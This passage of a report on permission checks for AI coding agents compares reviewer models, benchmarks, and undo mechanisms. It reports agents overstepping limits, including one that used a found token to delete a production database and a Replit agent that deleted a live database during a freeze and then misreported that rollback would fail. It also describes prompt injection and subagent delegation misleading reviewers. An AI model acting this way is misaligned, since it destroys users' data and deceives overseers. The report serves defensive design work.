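  "modified_before": {"no_later_than": "2026-01-01"},
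  "max_uses": 3,
  "expires": "2026-12-05T18:00:00Z"
}
```

The agent could delete the reports in up to three batches that afternoon without asking again. It couldn't choose a later date or another folder, and it would need a new approval the next day.

Writing such a grant by hand would take longer than answering the prompts, so the host has to suggest it. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra et al., 2026) presents ConLeash, a tool that suggests grants for MCP calls. When an agent tries to search a file, the user can allow searches in that file only or anywhere in its parent folder. In a 16-person study, participants granted these scoped permissions 3.5 times as often as they gave blanket permission for a tool under the usual prompts, and 15 preferred ConLeash.

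This shows that people will use narrower grants if the host offers them, but not that they choose the right ones. A grant for a parent folder can still include files the user has forgotten about. An expiry time at least limits how long such a mistake lasts.

### Previews

Before an action runs, a preview shows what it would change, for example by naming the 31 files in the cleanup task. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which show code changes line by line, were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action without close review, including running destructive or privileged commands. They suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but careful people may also be more likely to read diffs. In their paper, the idea that previews lead to better decisions is still a hypothesis.

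Previews also work better for some actions than others. A storage system can list the files that match a date, but nobody can reliably list the effects of an unfamiliar Python script without running it. Even an accurate list can be too long to read. If the cleanup covered 4,000 reports, the host might show the total, then list only the files that belong to colleagues or have no newer version. If the storage system records which reports replace which, a user who had meant "reports that a newer version has replaced" would then see the 19 files that should stay.

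## Intent confirmation by a second model

Instead of asking the user about every action, a host can have a second model judge whether the user would want it. Fatigue doesn't affect the model's reviews. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, Claude Code's auto mode, which uses such a reviewer, had a catch rate that stayed level in long sessions, while the human testers' rate fell. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode. For many developers, a model now answers most of the permission prompts they used to see.

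The reviewer has to infer the user's consent from a few written sentences. The products differ in what they give it to read and which actions they send to it.

### How auto mode reviews a call

Suppose an employee gives the cleanup task to Claude Code, and Claude proposes the `find` command that deletes every report last modified before 2026. In auto mode, the call goes through a fixed order, which *Choose a permission mode* sets out:

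1. Rules: Claude Code applies the user's own allow, deny and ask rules first, except for allow rules broad enough to permit any code.
2. Exemptions: Read-only actions and file edits inside the working directory run without a review, apart from edits to protected paths such as `.git`. Anthropic's reasoning is that developers can check ordinary edits through version control.
3. First stage: Everything else goes to a classifier, a separate model that answers only "block" or "allow". Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
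4. Second stage: If the first answer is "block", the classifier gets the same input again, with an instruction to reason before it decides.
5. Outcome: If the second answer is also "block", the command doesn't run and Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The `find` command is a shell command that changes files, so it reaches the classifier even if the reports are in the working directory.

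The classifier receives the user's messages, Claude's tool calls other than simple lookups, and the project's file of standing instructions. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier. It also removes tool results, because they can contain planted text. In the cleanup task, the classifier would not receive the uploaded file. If that file led Claude to propose deleting `/shared/contracts`, the classifier would compare the deletion with a request that mentions only reports, and should block it.

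This protection also deprives the classifier of information about which files the date selects or where a value came from. If Claude proposes to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't distinguish an identifier Claude found in a query from one it made up.

Anthropic tried other inputs before settling on these. The classifier did worse on a test set of overreaching actions when it also received Claude's text and the tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

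Two additions make up for some of the missing context. A separate probe scans tool results before Claude reads them and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to redirect the agent. Claude Code also runs `git status` before a command that could discard uncommitted work, and passes the result to the classifier. If the classifier returns no usable verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

### How Auto-review reviews a request

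Codex's Auto-review takes the user's place only at the edge of the sandbox. OpenAI calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it leaves the sandbox's limits as they were. A review has these steps:

1. Codex works inside the sandbox, where nothing that the sandbox and other policies already permit needs a review.
2. When an action needs more, Codex requests approval. Examples are a write outside the permitted folders, a connection to a blocked address, and an MCP call that requires approval.
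3. A separate Codex agent receives the exact request and a compact transcript, which includes the user's messages, Codex's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs. It doesn't receive Codex's hidden reasoning. It can run read-only checks of its own but rarely does.
4. The reviewer approves or denies the request and gives a reason.
5. After a denial, Codex has to find a materially safer approach or ask the user. It may not pursue the same result by another route. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, end the turn.

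After a denial, the user can approve one retry of exactly the same action. The retry goes through Auto-review again, and the reviewer can still refuse it if the policy doesn't let the user authorize that kind of action.

In the cleanup task, Codex can delete all 40 reports without review if `/shared/reports` is a writable folder, whereas auto mode would review the deletion. Both would review a shell command that deletes the contracts. Codex's reviewer receives tool outputs, so it might also receive the list of 31 files, but it could then receive the planted sentence as well.

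Kiro's "Approve for me", which Amazon launched in November 2026, is closer to auto mode. Giri and Raina explain that Kiro applies the user's rules first and sends any action they don't cover to an Anthropic model. In a week of internal use, the rules covered about 70 percent of actions and the model reviewed the other 30 percent, with a median time of under a second. The feature is off by default. The published figures measure how seldom Kiro interrupts people, but not how many unsafe actions the model catches.

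| | Auto mode | Auto-review | Approve for me |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model reviews | Calls that no rule or exemption settles | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary | Actions that no rule covers |
| Possible verdicts | Allow or block | Approve or deny | Allow, block or ask the user |
| After repeated blocks | Claude Code asks the user | Codex ends the turn | Kiro asks the user |

Kiro's third verdict seems useful for a request such as "Clear out the old reports", where the reviewer often can't tell what the user intended.

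### The companies' own measurements

Anthropic published its first results for auto mode in March 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier. It tested the classifier on ordinary calls and overreaching actions from its own staff's sessions, and on synthetic examples of data leaks.

| | Wrongly blocked, of 10,000 ordinary calls | Missed, of 52 overreaching actions | Missed, of 1,000 data leaks |
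|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also allows some dangerous actions that the first stage caught. An administrator of a production database might therefore prefer the first stage alone (the first row).

The 17 percent figure is about nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The set also leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, because it includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later.

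Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review on requests to leave the sandbox, all of which OpenAI's staff had approved in March 2026. The reviewer approved 99.1 percent of them. This rate measures agreement with people who may have been approving out of habit, so a perfect reviewer could have scored lower.

On synthetic cases, Auto-review denied 90.3 percent of overreaching actions and 99.3 percent of actions that followed a planted instruction to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The second rate falls to 90.2 percent when the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering, although the researchers often agreed with Auto-review that the actions it allowed weren't serious enough to block. The article gives no sample sizes for these tests.

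Auto-review denied seven of the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

The two companies' figures don't show which reviewer is better. Each company tested its own product on its own cases, and Auto-review receives only the requests the sandbox has already stopped.

### Harm in flagged sessions

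Among flagged sessions, Anthropic found serious unrequested harm less often in auto mode (2.4 percent) than under manual approval (6.3 percent). The comparison covers May and June 2026 and includes only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded the sessions from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a severity score of 7 or higher, such as deleting rows from a production database. Auto mode also had the lower share at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

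This result could be affected by how sessions were selected, as well as by differences between the people who choose each mode. If the safety systems flag a session because of an attempt that auto mode then blocks, that session adds to auto mode's total without containing any harm, which makes auto mode's share look lower than it should. Neither percentage is a rate for all sessions, since most sessions are presumably never flagged.

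### The Trajectory Labs injection tests

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both companies' products. The testers used Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, the latest public versions on 17 July 2026. They ran each of 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times, for 720 attempts per model, and did not share the scenarios with Anthropic. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaked data or fraud.

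| Product | Model | Attack success without a reviewer | With a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% for each |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Even without auto mode, the Claude models resisted almost every attack, so the test shows very little about what auto mode adds. For Codex, the drop is large, but the setting without a reviewer also removes the sandbox, so the test can't separate the reviewer's effect from the sandbox's.

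The zero is also less precise than it would be with 720 independent attempts, because the ten runs of each scenario aren't independent. If the 72 scenarios are treated as the sample, the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4 percent. The testers had tuned the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the table. They also supplied their own browser tools, which lacked the safeguards in each company's browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the figures.

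The developer Willison (2026) responded that he would like to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation. Success rates depend heavily on which attacks are tested. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that planted instructions succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 3.77 percent of attempts in OpenAI's own tests that August. Trajectory Labs found a rate of 19.03 percent for the same model without a reviewer.

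### "Clean up the PR"

In most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission for the action.

In Anthropic's example, the user tells an agent to "Clean up the PR", or pull request, a set of proposed code changes that colleagues can review. The agent decides to tidy the PR's history with a force-push, a command that overwrites the branch on the shared server and can erase other people's work. The classifier detects the force-push, finds the user's request to clean up the PR, and allows the command. But the user might only have wanted clearer comments and a better description.

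The classifier's mistake is treating an action that serves the user's goal as one the user has authorized. In its instructions, Anthropic warns the classifier that "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a batch of branches, and that "can we fix this?" is a question, not an order. The classifier still makes the mistake, sometimes because the user approved a similar action earlier in the session. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

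The cleanup request can be misread in the same way. "Clear out the old reports" could seem to cover emptying the recycle bin, deleting the reports' backups, or removing a colleague's drafts. These actions are all related to the request, but the user didn't mention any of them.

One partial remedy is to have the classifier refuse the worst actions even if the user consents to them. Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, which includes sending code or secrets to outside parties. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

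Users can also state a boundary in the conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier should then block pushes until the user lifts the restriction. But the classifier rereads the conversation at each check, and Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space. If the shortened version omits the user's message, the classifier can no longer enforce the boundary. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must stay in force.

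### When the request leaves out the limits

A test from November 2026 distinguishes a reviewer's poor judgment from its lack of information. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba, on 128 maintenance tasks such as canceling jobs and cleaning up old files. Many of the requests were deliberately vague. For example, one asked the agent to delete outdated files from a range of experiments, but the benchmark's answer key permits deleting only the user's own files.

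| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the three reviewer models blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorized ones. However, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor any earlier tool output. The reviewers could not have checked actions against those rules, though a more cautious model might have requested clarification.

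Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the permitted scope, such as "only files that belong to Alex", to each request and sent the same actions to the reviewers again. The share of out-of-scope actions that got through fell to 8 percent for Claude Code, 20 percent for Qwen Code and 20 to 26 percent for Codex. All three also blocked fewer authorized actions.

A stronger reviewer didn't help in the same way. With the original requests, a more capable OpenAI model approved 82 of Codex's 84 out-of-scope actions, while the usual model approved 77 in the same test. For Claude Code, misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

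The added sentence affected the agents even more. When they repeated all the tasks with the scope stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. For the cleanup task, an employee would therefore gain more from writing "only my team's reports, and only those that a newer version has replaced" than from a better reviewer.

These statements came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct. A real user would sometimes forget a rule, and Yang and colleagues didn't test incomplete statements. Their samples of out-of-scope actions are also small, particularly for Claude Code.

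### Effects that the text doesn't show

A clear request doesn't help if the reviewer can't tell what a command does. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a user asks the agent to run one of the project's own tools, and the tool also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. In one case, the user asks for a database migration with `make migrate`, and the agent's call matches the request word for word, but the command also drops three tables.

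With auto mode on, harm still occurred in 62.7 percent of these tasks and in 14.8 percent of the 682 tasks in a broader benchmark. Both tests used a GLM model as the agent and an OpenAI model as auto mode's classifier, so they measure Anthropic's design more than the product customers use.

Wu and colleagues propose Caper, which runs the command first, in a container with no network access. It records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which connections it tried to make. A reviewer model then receives a short report of these effects. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the result; otherwise, it restores the container to its earlier state. In the migration case, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough for the reviewer to block the command.

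When Caper replaced the classifier inside Claude Code, the share of tasks that ended in harm fell to 6.9 percent for tasks with hidden effects and 10.0 percent for the broader set. Each dangerous task also had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Standalone Caper blocked 1.0 percent of these twins. When a model only predicted the effects from the command and the files it referred to, the reviewer blocked 61.8 percent of the twins. This version prevented about as much harm as Caper, but people would probably switch it off because it blocked so many safe tasks.

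Caper can't judge an action this way if its effect is outside the container. A request to delete files at a cloud storage company would either fail in the trial run or actually delete the files.

### Tasks that one agent gives another

In some systems, an orchestrating agent writes a task for a subagent, which carries it out and reports back. This creates a problem for a reviewer that checks the user's messages for consent, because the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message in the subagent's conversation.

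Suppose the orchestrator in the cleanup task follows the uploaded file and starts a subagent with the instruction "Delete the folder `/shared/contracts`". A reviewer that receives only the subagent's conversation finds an explicit request for this deletion and no sign that the employee never made it.

While checking their method for testing auto mode, Sharma and colleagues put the instruction for each call in the user's input, and auto mode allowed every call they tried. That is reasonable if the user wrote the instruction, but it leaves no protection if a manipulated agent wrote it.

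Auto mode therefore reviews delegated work at three points:

1. Before the subagent starts, the classifier checks the task against the original conversation, where the user's real request is still available.
2. While the subagent works, the classifier reviews its actions under the same rules as the main agent's.
3. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, in case planted text misled it along the way. If something looks wrong, Claude Code adds a warning to the results.

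The first check matters most for the contracts, because the third comes after the deletion. Anthropic described the first check in its March article, but according to its documentation, versions of Claude Code before 2.1.178 lacked it. Newer versions also review messages between agents.

It might be safer to also give the subagent's reviewer the employee's original sentence, labeled to distinguish it from the orchestrator's instruction. The reviewer could then check each deletion against what the employee wrote, no matter how many agents had passed the task along.

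### Limits that the companies state

Anthropic warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. OpenAI says that Auto-review gives no deterministic guarantee and should supplement a well-designed sandbox, not replace it. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, partly because it never reviews what happens inside the sandbox.

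Red-teamers have misled reviewers of this kind into approving actions they should have blocked. After a two-week pilot with the safety company Apollo Research, Anthropic strengthened auto mode's classifier, and the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. These attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects from Claude unprompted, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

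A reviewer can also approve an action that it recognizes the user hasn't authorized. Codex's reviewer rates both how far the user has authorized an action and how risky it is. In one run by Yang and colleagues with the scope stated, it gave 76 out-of-scope actions a low rating for authorization. It blocked all 46 that it considered high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it considered medium-risk. In 15 of those 16 cases, its reasons mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small. It thus let a favorable guess about the damage make up for missing consent, usually without checking with the system that held the data whether anyone could restore it.

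## Reversibility: who knows whether an action can be undone

Whether an action can be undone depends on facts outside the call, such as what the storage system has kept, for how long, and who has already seen the change. The model, the user and any reviewer model usually have to guess these facts.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

- A destructive action deletes or overwrites something instead of only adding to it.
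- An irreversible action leaves a change that nobody can put back.
- An idempotent action has no further effect when someone repeats it with the same arguments.
- A compensable action is one that a later action can offset, as a refund offsets a payment, though some difference may remain.

| Action | Destructive | Irreversible | Idempotent | Compensable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a file to the trash | Yes, it removes the file from its folder | No, until someone empties the trash | Yes | Not needed, since the user can restore the file |
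| Delete a file permanently | Yes | Yes, unless a backup or snapshot exists | Yes | Sometimes, by writing the file again |
| Force-push to a shared branch | Yes, it overwrites the branch | Only if nobody has kept the old commits | Yes, unless a colleague pushes in between | Partly, by redoing the lost work |
| Send an email | No, it adds a message | Yes, once it arrives | No, the recipient gets two copies | Partly, with a correction |
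| Make a payment | No, it adds a transaction | Usually | No, unless the service recognizes an idempotency key | Yes, with a refund |

A host that requires confirmation only for destructive calls would require it before moving a report to the trash, which can be undone, but would email a confidential report to a stranger without confirmation.

The term "idempotent" can also mislead, because a permanent deletion is safe to repeat but may not be safe the first time. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can revise their work, uses the word for actions that don't change the outside world, a definition that would exclude every row in the table.

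In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose rating each call on a five-level scale: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. A call counts as restorable only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent's account can write that state back without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A log of deleted file names would fail the first condition, and a backup that only an administrator can restore would fail the second.

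They drafted ratings for 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. Of the 203 tools that can change something, they rated 115 irreversible and only 31 restorable. These ratings are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more severe. If people with time to study a tool can't settle its rating, a user with a few seconds to answer a prompt will probably do worse.

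### State that the command doesn't show

The command `git reset --hard` returns the files that Git tracks to their last committed version. In a clean repository, where everything is committed, it changes nothing:

```text
$ git status --short
$ git reset --hard
```

In a repository with unfinished work, the same command destroys that work:

```text
$ git status --short
 M forecast.py
 M budget.csv
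$ git reset --hard
```

The two lines beginning with `M` list files edited since the last commit. Git has no committed copy of those edits, so it can't restore them.

This is why Claude Code now shows its classifier the repository's status before such a command. Anthropic lists this among the context it added after Apollo Research's attacks. The check adds little overhead because Git can report a repository's state instantly without changing anything. Few other systems offer an equally simple way to find out what a command would destroy.

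Version control is also why auto mode exempts ordinary project edits from review, but Anthropic describes these edits only as reviewable, which is slightly weaker than reversible. If a developer works on `forecast.py` all morning without committing and Claude then overwrites the file, Git can restore only the last committed version. The exemption is therefore safest for people who commit often, and it leaves files that Git doesn't track with little protection.

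Anthropic's default block rules treat force-pushing over history as irreversible loss, although a colleague who still has the old commits on their computer could push them back. This caution is reasonable because the classifier can't find out whether any colleague has them.

What people do afterwards matters too. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, had a second writer change it, and then tried to undo the agent's edit in three ways:

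| Method | Later change in another paragraph | Later change on the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole file from a snapshot | Erases the later change | Erases the later change |
| Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Refuses, and the later change survives | Refuses, and the later change survives |
| Merge the versions | Removes only the agent's edit | Refuses, and the later change survives |

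Each result held for all four versions of the test file. Suppose the cleanup agent deletes 31 reports and a colleague then updates one of the nine that remain. Restoring the whole folder from a snapshot would recover the 31 reports but erase the colleague's update. Restoring only the missing files would keep the update.

### Undo in the tool

A tool's developer can make the ordinary operation reversible. `delete_files` can move files to a trash folder, and `send_email` can save a draft or wait ten minutes before sending. The agent doesn't need to be told about this, and a manipulated agent can't bypass it as long as the tool offers no irreversible version of the operation.

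But the protection covers only that tool, and a shell command such as the earlier `find` with `-delete` bypasses it.

Delayed sending also differs from undo because it only lets the user cancel an email during the ten minutes before it is sent. Once sent, the email is as irreversible as any other.

### Undo in the host

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, made an early proposal for building undo into the software that runs an agent's actions. They argue that people often find it easier to judge an action's result than to judge the action in advance. GoEX therefore runs the action first, and the user then keeps or reverses it. It has two ways to reverse a change:

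1. Reversal: A model writes a second action that should cancel the first, such as deleting a message that the agent posted. GoEX can test a file or database reversal on a small copy in a container.
2. Versioning: GoEX keeps the earlier state. For a database, it holds the transaction open until the user commits or cancels it. For files, it uses Git.

Versioning gives a stronger guarantee, but other users of the database may have to wait while the transaction stays open. Reversal avoids the wait but depends on the model correctly choosing the action that undoes the first. For calls to web services, GoEX records which reversals worked, so that a model is "wrong at most once". Even one failure can be too many if the reversal was supposed to recover a customer database. Developers who need a guarantee can supply the reversals themselves.

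Later systems plan the reversal before anything fails. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM (2025) prepares a compensating action for each step of a workflow and runs these actions in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS groups actions into transactions and has a separate undo agent reverse them if a severity measure worsens.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, measured what checkpoints do for an agent's work. Each time the model makes a decision, AgentRewind saves both the conversation and the files in the workspace. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint, restore both, and leave itself a note about what went wrong. On 82 engineering tasks with GPT-5.4, the success rate was:

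| Setup | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the conversation | 65.9% |
| Without the note | 51.2% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |

An agent that rewound its conversation but not its files did worse than one that couldn't rewind at all. After rewinding, it worked from a record that no longer matched the actual files.

In one task, an agent ran a script with the wrong setting and overwrote six test files it was supposed to preserve. Without rewinding, the agent later created similar files, but with different contents. With AgentRewind, it recovered the originals and kept the repairs it had already made to the code. Undo should fix this kind of accident, though the study measured completed tasks rather than prevented harm.

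*DeltaBox* (2026), a system for saving and restoring sandboxes, saves a checkpoint in 10.83 milliseconds and restores one in 1.86, so speed is not much of an obstacle to undoing changes inside a sandbox. It restores running programs as well as files. When an agent relies on Git to reset its files, running programs are not restored and may continue with data in memory that no longer matches the disk.

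Rewinding can also throw away good work, so how an agent triggers a rewind matters. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the model's rollback tool accepts only a reason and can't change the environment directly.

AgentRewind restores only the workspace directory. It can't undo network requests or calls to outside services, and rewinding past one risks repeating it. If an agent pays an invoice, hits a problem and returns to a checkpoint from before the payment, its restored conversation no longer contains the payment, so it may pay again. The note might warn the agent, but a record outside the model's control would be more reliable. Waghmare and Sufi describe ACRFence, a system that keeps such a record of irreversible effects and uses it to restrict retries.

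### Undo in the remote service

A remote service can keep old versions of its data, delay permanent deletion, and reverse changes no matter which program requested them. It also has the most reliable information about what it can restore. But it may not offer undo for changes made through some of its interfaces.

In spring 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, found an access token on a developer's computer and used it to delete a production database hosted by Railway, a cloud company. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that a deletion from Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. The same deletion through the API, which programs use, took effect immediately and made the backups appear unavailable. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes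 company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

Railway recovered the data. It then gave API deletions the same 48-hour recovery period and delayed the deletion of backups too. Before this change, an agent that had learned from the dashboard's documentation that deletions were reversible would have been wrong about its API call. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer who had lost a database in April asked for help, and an employee replied that the recovery period didn't cover API deletions.

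The token was a separate failure because it gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to one project. A narrower token might have prevented the deletion, and the delay would have made it reversible.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company that hosts and runs software projects. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, but according to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

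The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. Lemkin tried it anyway and recovered the data. LatestLY reproduces the post in which Lemkin reported that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." The agent's wrong answer could have made the loss permanent, because Lemkin might have stopped looking or waited until the old versions expired.

Several layers could have changed the outcome:

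- The model had the instruction not to change anything, but an instruction can't block a call.
- Replit's platform could have prevented the deletion by giving the agent a separate development database and no access to the live one. It controlled both the agent and the hosting, so it didn't need anyone else's cooperation. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced this separation after the incident.
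- The database's stored history made recovery possible. Replit could also have shown Lemkin the available restore points directly, instead of leaving the agent to describe them.

Replit users can now return a development database to a checkpoint and a production database to a chosen moment within the last 7 or 28 days, depending on their plan, according to Replit's *Data recovery*. The production database and the application's code are restored separately, so a user who restores only one could be left with code that expects different data from what the database contains.

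Unlike restoring a development database, restoring a live one to an earlier moment also removes any orders or messages that customers have added since then, unless somebody saves them first and adds them back.

### A reversibility hint in the protocol

MCP's existing annotations can show that a tool is destructive but not whether its effects can be undone. Dumbris's *MCP Tool Annotations* describes a proposed `reversibleHint` that would separate a tool that moves files to the trash from one that erases them. Dumbris writes for a company that would benefit from richer annotations because its proxy uses them.

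Some evidence suggests that the current annotations leave a gap. Waghmare and Sufi converted the annotations of 481 tools to their five levels and found that 118 differed from their own draft ratings. For 61 of these, the difference would change whether the host asks the user. A host using the annotations would skip 20 prompts that the ratings require and add 41 that they don't. None of the 13 tools rated compensable matched, because no combination of hints can express compensation. The draft ratings are themselves doubtful, so these differences don't show which scheme is right.

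A true-or-false hint would also be too coarse. Whether Railway's deletion could be undone depended on the route, and files in a trash folder can be restored only until it is emptied. A false claim of reversibility, like a false `readOnlyHint`, could also suppress a necessary prompt, so a host that relied on it would need what Model Context Protocol calls a contract instead of a hint.

A better source would be an answer from the storage system about this particular call. Patil and colleagues suggest that services offer a dry run, which reports what a call would do without doing it. For the cleanup task, the answer could look like this:

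```json
{
  "would_delete": 31,
  "recoverable": true,
  "recoverable_until": "2027-01-04T18:00:00Z",
  "restore_with": "restore_files",
  "restorable_by": "agent_account"
}
```

The host could save the deadline for undoing an action and show it to the user. This information would still come from the service, so it would be only as reliable as the service's undo feature, which somebody should occasionally test by restoring a file.

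### Can undo replace approval?

Relying on undo makes the most sense for private files and databases. People miss many dangerous prompts, but a user who sees an empty folder can recognize the mistake without understanding the command. If restoring the files takes a minute, asking before every deletion may use more attention than it saves.

Undo works only if somebody notices the mistake in time. A user who discovers in March that the December cleanup removed 19 current reports can't recover them from a trash folder that keeps files for 30 days. Undo also requires that the agent can't delete the backups along with the data.

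Disclosures are different because a backup can't undo them. Deleting a message from a public channel doesn't make its readers forget it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore rate deliberate disclosure to outsiders as irreversible even when the sender can delete the message, and they don't let an operator lower that rating by adding a backup. Anthropic's severity scale for flagged sessions similarly ranks leaking a company's entire source code (10) above deleting production data (7) and overwriting a scratch file (0).

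Payments fall between actions that can be undone and those that can't. A refund can offset a payment to an honest supplier, though it may take a few days and exclude a fee. A payment to a thief can be offset only if the thief, a bank or an insurer returns the money.

For actions that can't be undone, GoEX falls back on "damage confinement", which means restricting what the agent can do. For example, an agent might be allowed to read email but not send it. The GoEX prototype decides which service's credentials to release by searching the user's request for the service's name. This is a crude way to limit scope, but it takes effect before the action.

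Even a read-only tool can disclose something, since an agent can put private data into the address of a web page that it fetches. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule for this on 2,158 recorded agent runs. Once an agent has read any data, their rule treats every call that could send data out as irreversible, unless it goes to an approved destination. They compared it with a simpler rule that asks before every write:

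| Rule | Attack actions stopped for approval | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every write | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Also ask before possible disclosures | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, with automatic backups | 29 of 29 | 1,903 |

The wider rule caught 11 more attacks but led to nine more requests. It caught all 11 because it treated web fetches as possible disclosures. The automatic backups, the part that resembles undo, prevented only one request in the harmless runs.

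That result is weak support for the idea that undo can replace approval, though undo had little chance to help in this test. The simulated backups covered only additions to files, and just 15 of the 59 additions in the data qualified. All the runs came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody answered the requests. An agent that mostly edits local files would probably benefit much more.

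In the extended cleanup task, the agent deletes reports and then emails Dana a list of them. If deleted reports stay in a trash folder for 30 days, the host could reasonably allow the deletion without a prompt and tell the user how to reverse it. The email needs to be checked before it is sent, because restoring the reports won't recall an email that has a salary file attached or went to the wrong Dana.

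## Which layer should own which check

To own a check is to have the final say on it. By default, the main frameworks, protocols and coding agents give that say to different layers:

| System | Scope | Intent | Reversibility | If a check fails or nobody is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | The developer, by choosing tools and credentials | Nobody, unless the developer adds a review step | The tool's author | Without a review step, the call runs; with one, the agent pauses until somebody answers |
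| LlamaIndex | The developer, by choosing tools | The tool's author, if the tool includes a review step | The tool's author | The call runs if the tool exists |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | Stripe's servers, through the key's permissions | Nobody, unless the developer adds a check | Nobody in advance; a refund may offset a payment later | Stripe refuses operations that the key doesn't permit, and other calls go ahead |
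| MCP | The tool server | The host, as a recommendation | Nobody; the server can only hint that a tool is destructive | A server that refuses returns an error; the host's developer decides what happens when nobody can answer |
| Codex | The operating system, through the sandbox | The user, for requests to leave the sandbox | Nobody; Codex recommends read-only mode for folders without version control | The sandbox still refuses, and a reviewer model's error or timeout also blocks the action |
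| Claude Code | The host's rules, with an optional sandbox | A reviewer model, in recent interactive versions | The reviewer model, by its own estimate | Without a usable verdict, Claude Code denies the call; one mode denies everything that would need a prompt |
| Kiro | The user's rules | The user, with an optional reviewer model | No known check | After repeated blocks, Kiro asks the user |

The systems differ most in the last column. LangChain and LlamaIndex run a call if nobody has added a check, whereas Codex and Claude Code mostly refuse it. Applications that developers build on Claude Code also start in a mode that denies any call needing approval if the developer has provided no way to approve it. The reversibility column is nearly empty because none of these systems normally checks with the storage service whether anyone could restore the affected files.

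Four requirements for a good owner help to judge these choices, and they don't always lead to the same layer.

### Out of reach of the attacker's text

An agent that has read an attacker's text may propose any call. If the same text can also change a check's rule or verdict, the check gives no protection against that attacker. Each check therefore has to belong to a layer that the text can't change.

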